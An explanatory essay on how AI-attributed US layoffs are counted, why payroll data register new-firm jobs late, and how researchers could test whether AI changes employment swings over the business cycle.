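The most widely reported figures on AI job losses come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It records the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. US employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these, or 28%, to AI (中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). They attributed 33% to market and economic conditions.

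In the first eleven months of 2026, employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, or 21% of the total. The figure for the same months of 2025 was 54,694, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). Employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since the firm began counting them separately in 2023.

These are small numbers for the US labor market. The 2026 figure averages about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of actual layoffs in October. The monthly count varies widely, from 38,579 in May to about 1,300 in October, because a few large companies can determine the total. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CME Group (2026) cautions that the count does not separate planned near-term cuts from later ones.

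Companies also have a reason to blame AI for layoffs because, as Brookings points out, this can be less embarrassing for a chief executive than admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labor data company Lightcast think a company has to name the work AI will change for its claim to be credible. Even then, the company may have reorganized because sales were weak, so AI and weak sales can both contribute to the same cut.

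The count also misses work that disappears without a layoff, such as vacancies AI filled in Fofanah's simulation or jobs clients no longer give to freelancers.

The announcements are most useful for showing which employers have begun to plan around AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons in November, the industry's highest monthly total on record and slightly above that of November 2008. Official data also show a decline in insurance employment, of 3% in the year to October.

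### Why new jobs appear late in payroll data

Payroll data can also make AI's effect look worse than it is, because an existing firm can cut jobs sooner than a new one can create them. Suppose a software company uses AI to answer customer questions and cuts ten support jobs this year. At about the same time, a former employee starts a business, uses AI to build a new product alone for two years and then hires ten people. Payrolls fall by ten this year and don't recover until the new business hires.

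Official surveys add a further delay because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds new businesses to its employer survey only twice a year. Until then, it estimates their effect on jobs with a statistical model. The survey excludes founders who work for themselves without an incorporated company.

Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, found that new US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year from 1982 to 1998, when computers were spreading, while existing firms lost almost 1 million on balance. By 1998, firms started in 1978 or later provided 42% of all jobs. But new firms always account for many new jobs, so these totals do not show that computers caused the growth. In the industries most exposed to automation, the early losses at existing firms are clear, but the later gains at new firms are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

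There are early signs of a similar response to AI. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found that the number of new businesses rose by 10% to 20% in industries where AI can help founders most. So far, jobs at newly opened workplaces in exposed industries have not visibly increased as a result.

Their model also shows why the lack of a clear effect in payroll data is weak evidence that there is none. If AI efficiency rose by 50% at once, paid hours would fall by 4.6% immediately and recover in about three years. If the same gain were spread over seven years, hours would never fall by more than about 0.2%, too little to distinguish from no effect in official data. In a recession, jobs at existing firms would disappear at the usual time, but their replacements would arrive even later, because fewer people start businesses when credit and customers are scarce.

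### How to recognize a changed cycle

To find out whether AI has changed the business cycle, researchers would need to follow the same firms before, during and after a downturn, with monthly data on sales, AI use and staff. A firm might have 80 employees and AI that does the work of 20 more. If its sales fall by 10% and later recover, the three competing answers predict different patterns in its staffing and AI use.

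| Answer | Before the slump | In the slump | After the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI absorbs the swing | 80 people, 20 AI | 80 people, 10 AI | 80 people, 20 AI |
| Human jobs swing more | 80 people, 20 AI | 70 people, 20 AI | 80 people, 20 AI |
| Jobs disappear for good | 80 people, 20 AI | 70 people, 20 AI | 70 people, 30 AI |

The last two rows are identical during the slump, so a study that ended at the bottom of a recession could not distinguish them. The data would have to cover at least the first two years of the recovery, since earlier jobless recoveries lasted about that long.

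With many firms, researchers could estimate

ΔH = (β + γA) × ΔS + error,

where ΔH is the percentage change in a firm's employees, ΔS is the percentage change in its sales, and A is the share of its work that AI did before the slump. If β is 0.5 and γ is −0.4, a firm without AI cuts its staff by 5% when sales fall by 10%, while one where AI did half of the work cuts only 3%. A negative γ means that AI steadies human jobs, and a positive γ means that they swing more. Repeating the estimate after sales have recovered would show whether the jobs came back.

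Employment data should separate permanent employees, fixed-term staff, agency temps and freelancers, because AI may protect the core staff while replacing everyone else. Data on AI should separate payment by use from long commitments, because a firm with a long commitment could cut people first. The data should also include how much AI a firm uses, not only what it pays, because if the price of AI falls by half, a firm can spend less on it while giving it more work.

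No source has all of this. Ramp's data cover clients' spending on AI and freelancers but not their headcount, while ADP's data cover headcount but not AI spending. Spain's social security records identify every employee's contract type, so linking them to firms' AI purchases would be a good start. The link has to exist before a recession begins, because researchers need to know how much AI each firm was using at the peak of the business cycle.

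Firms that use a lot of AI may also differ in other ways, a problem that weakened Cappelli and Neumark's test of whether temps protect core staff. Researchers could reduce it by comparing each firm's response to lost sales with its response to similar losses before 2022. They could start before the next recession, since individual firms lose customers every month. But they can learn only from a general downturn whether the price of AI falls far enough for firms to replace more people with it, and to measure this they would have to compare whole industries or countries as well as firms.
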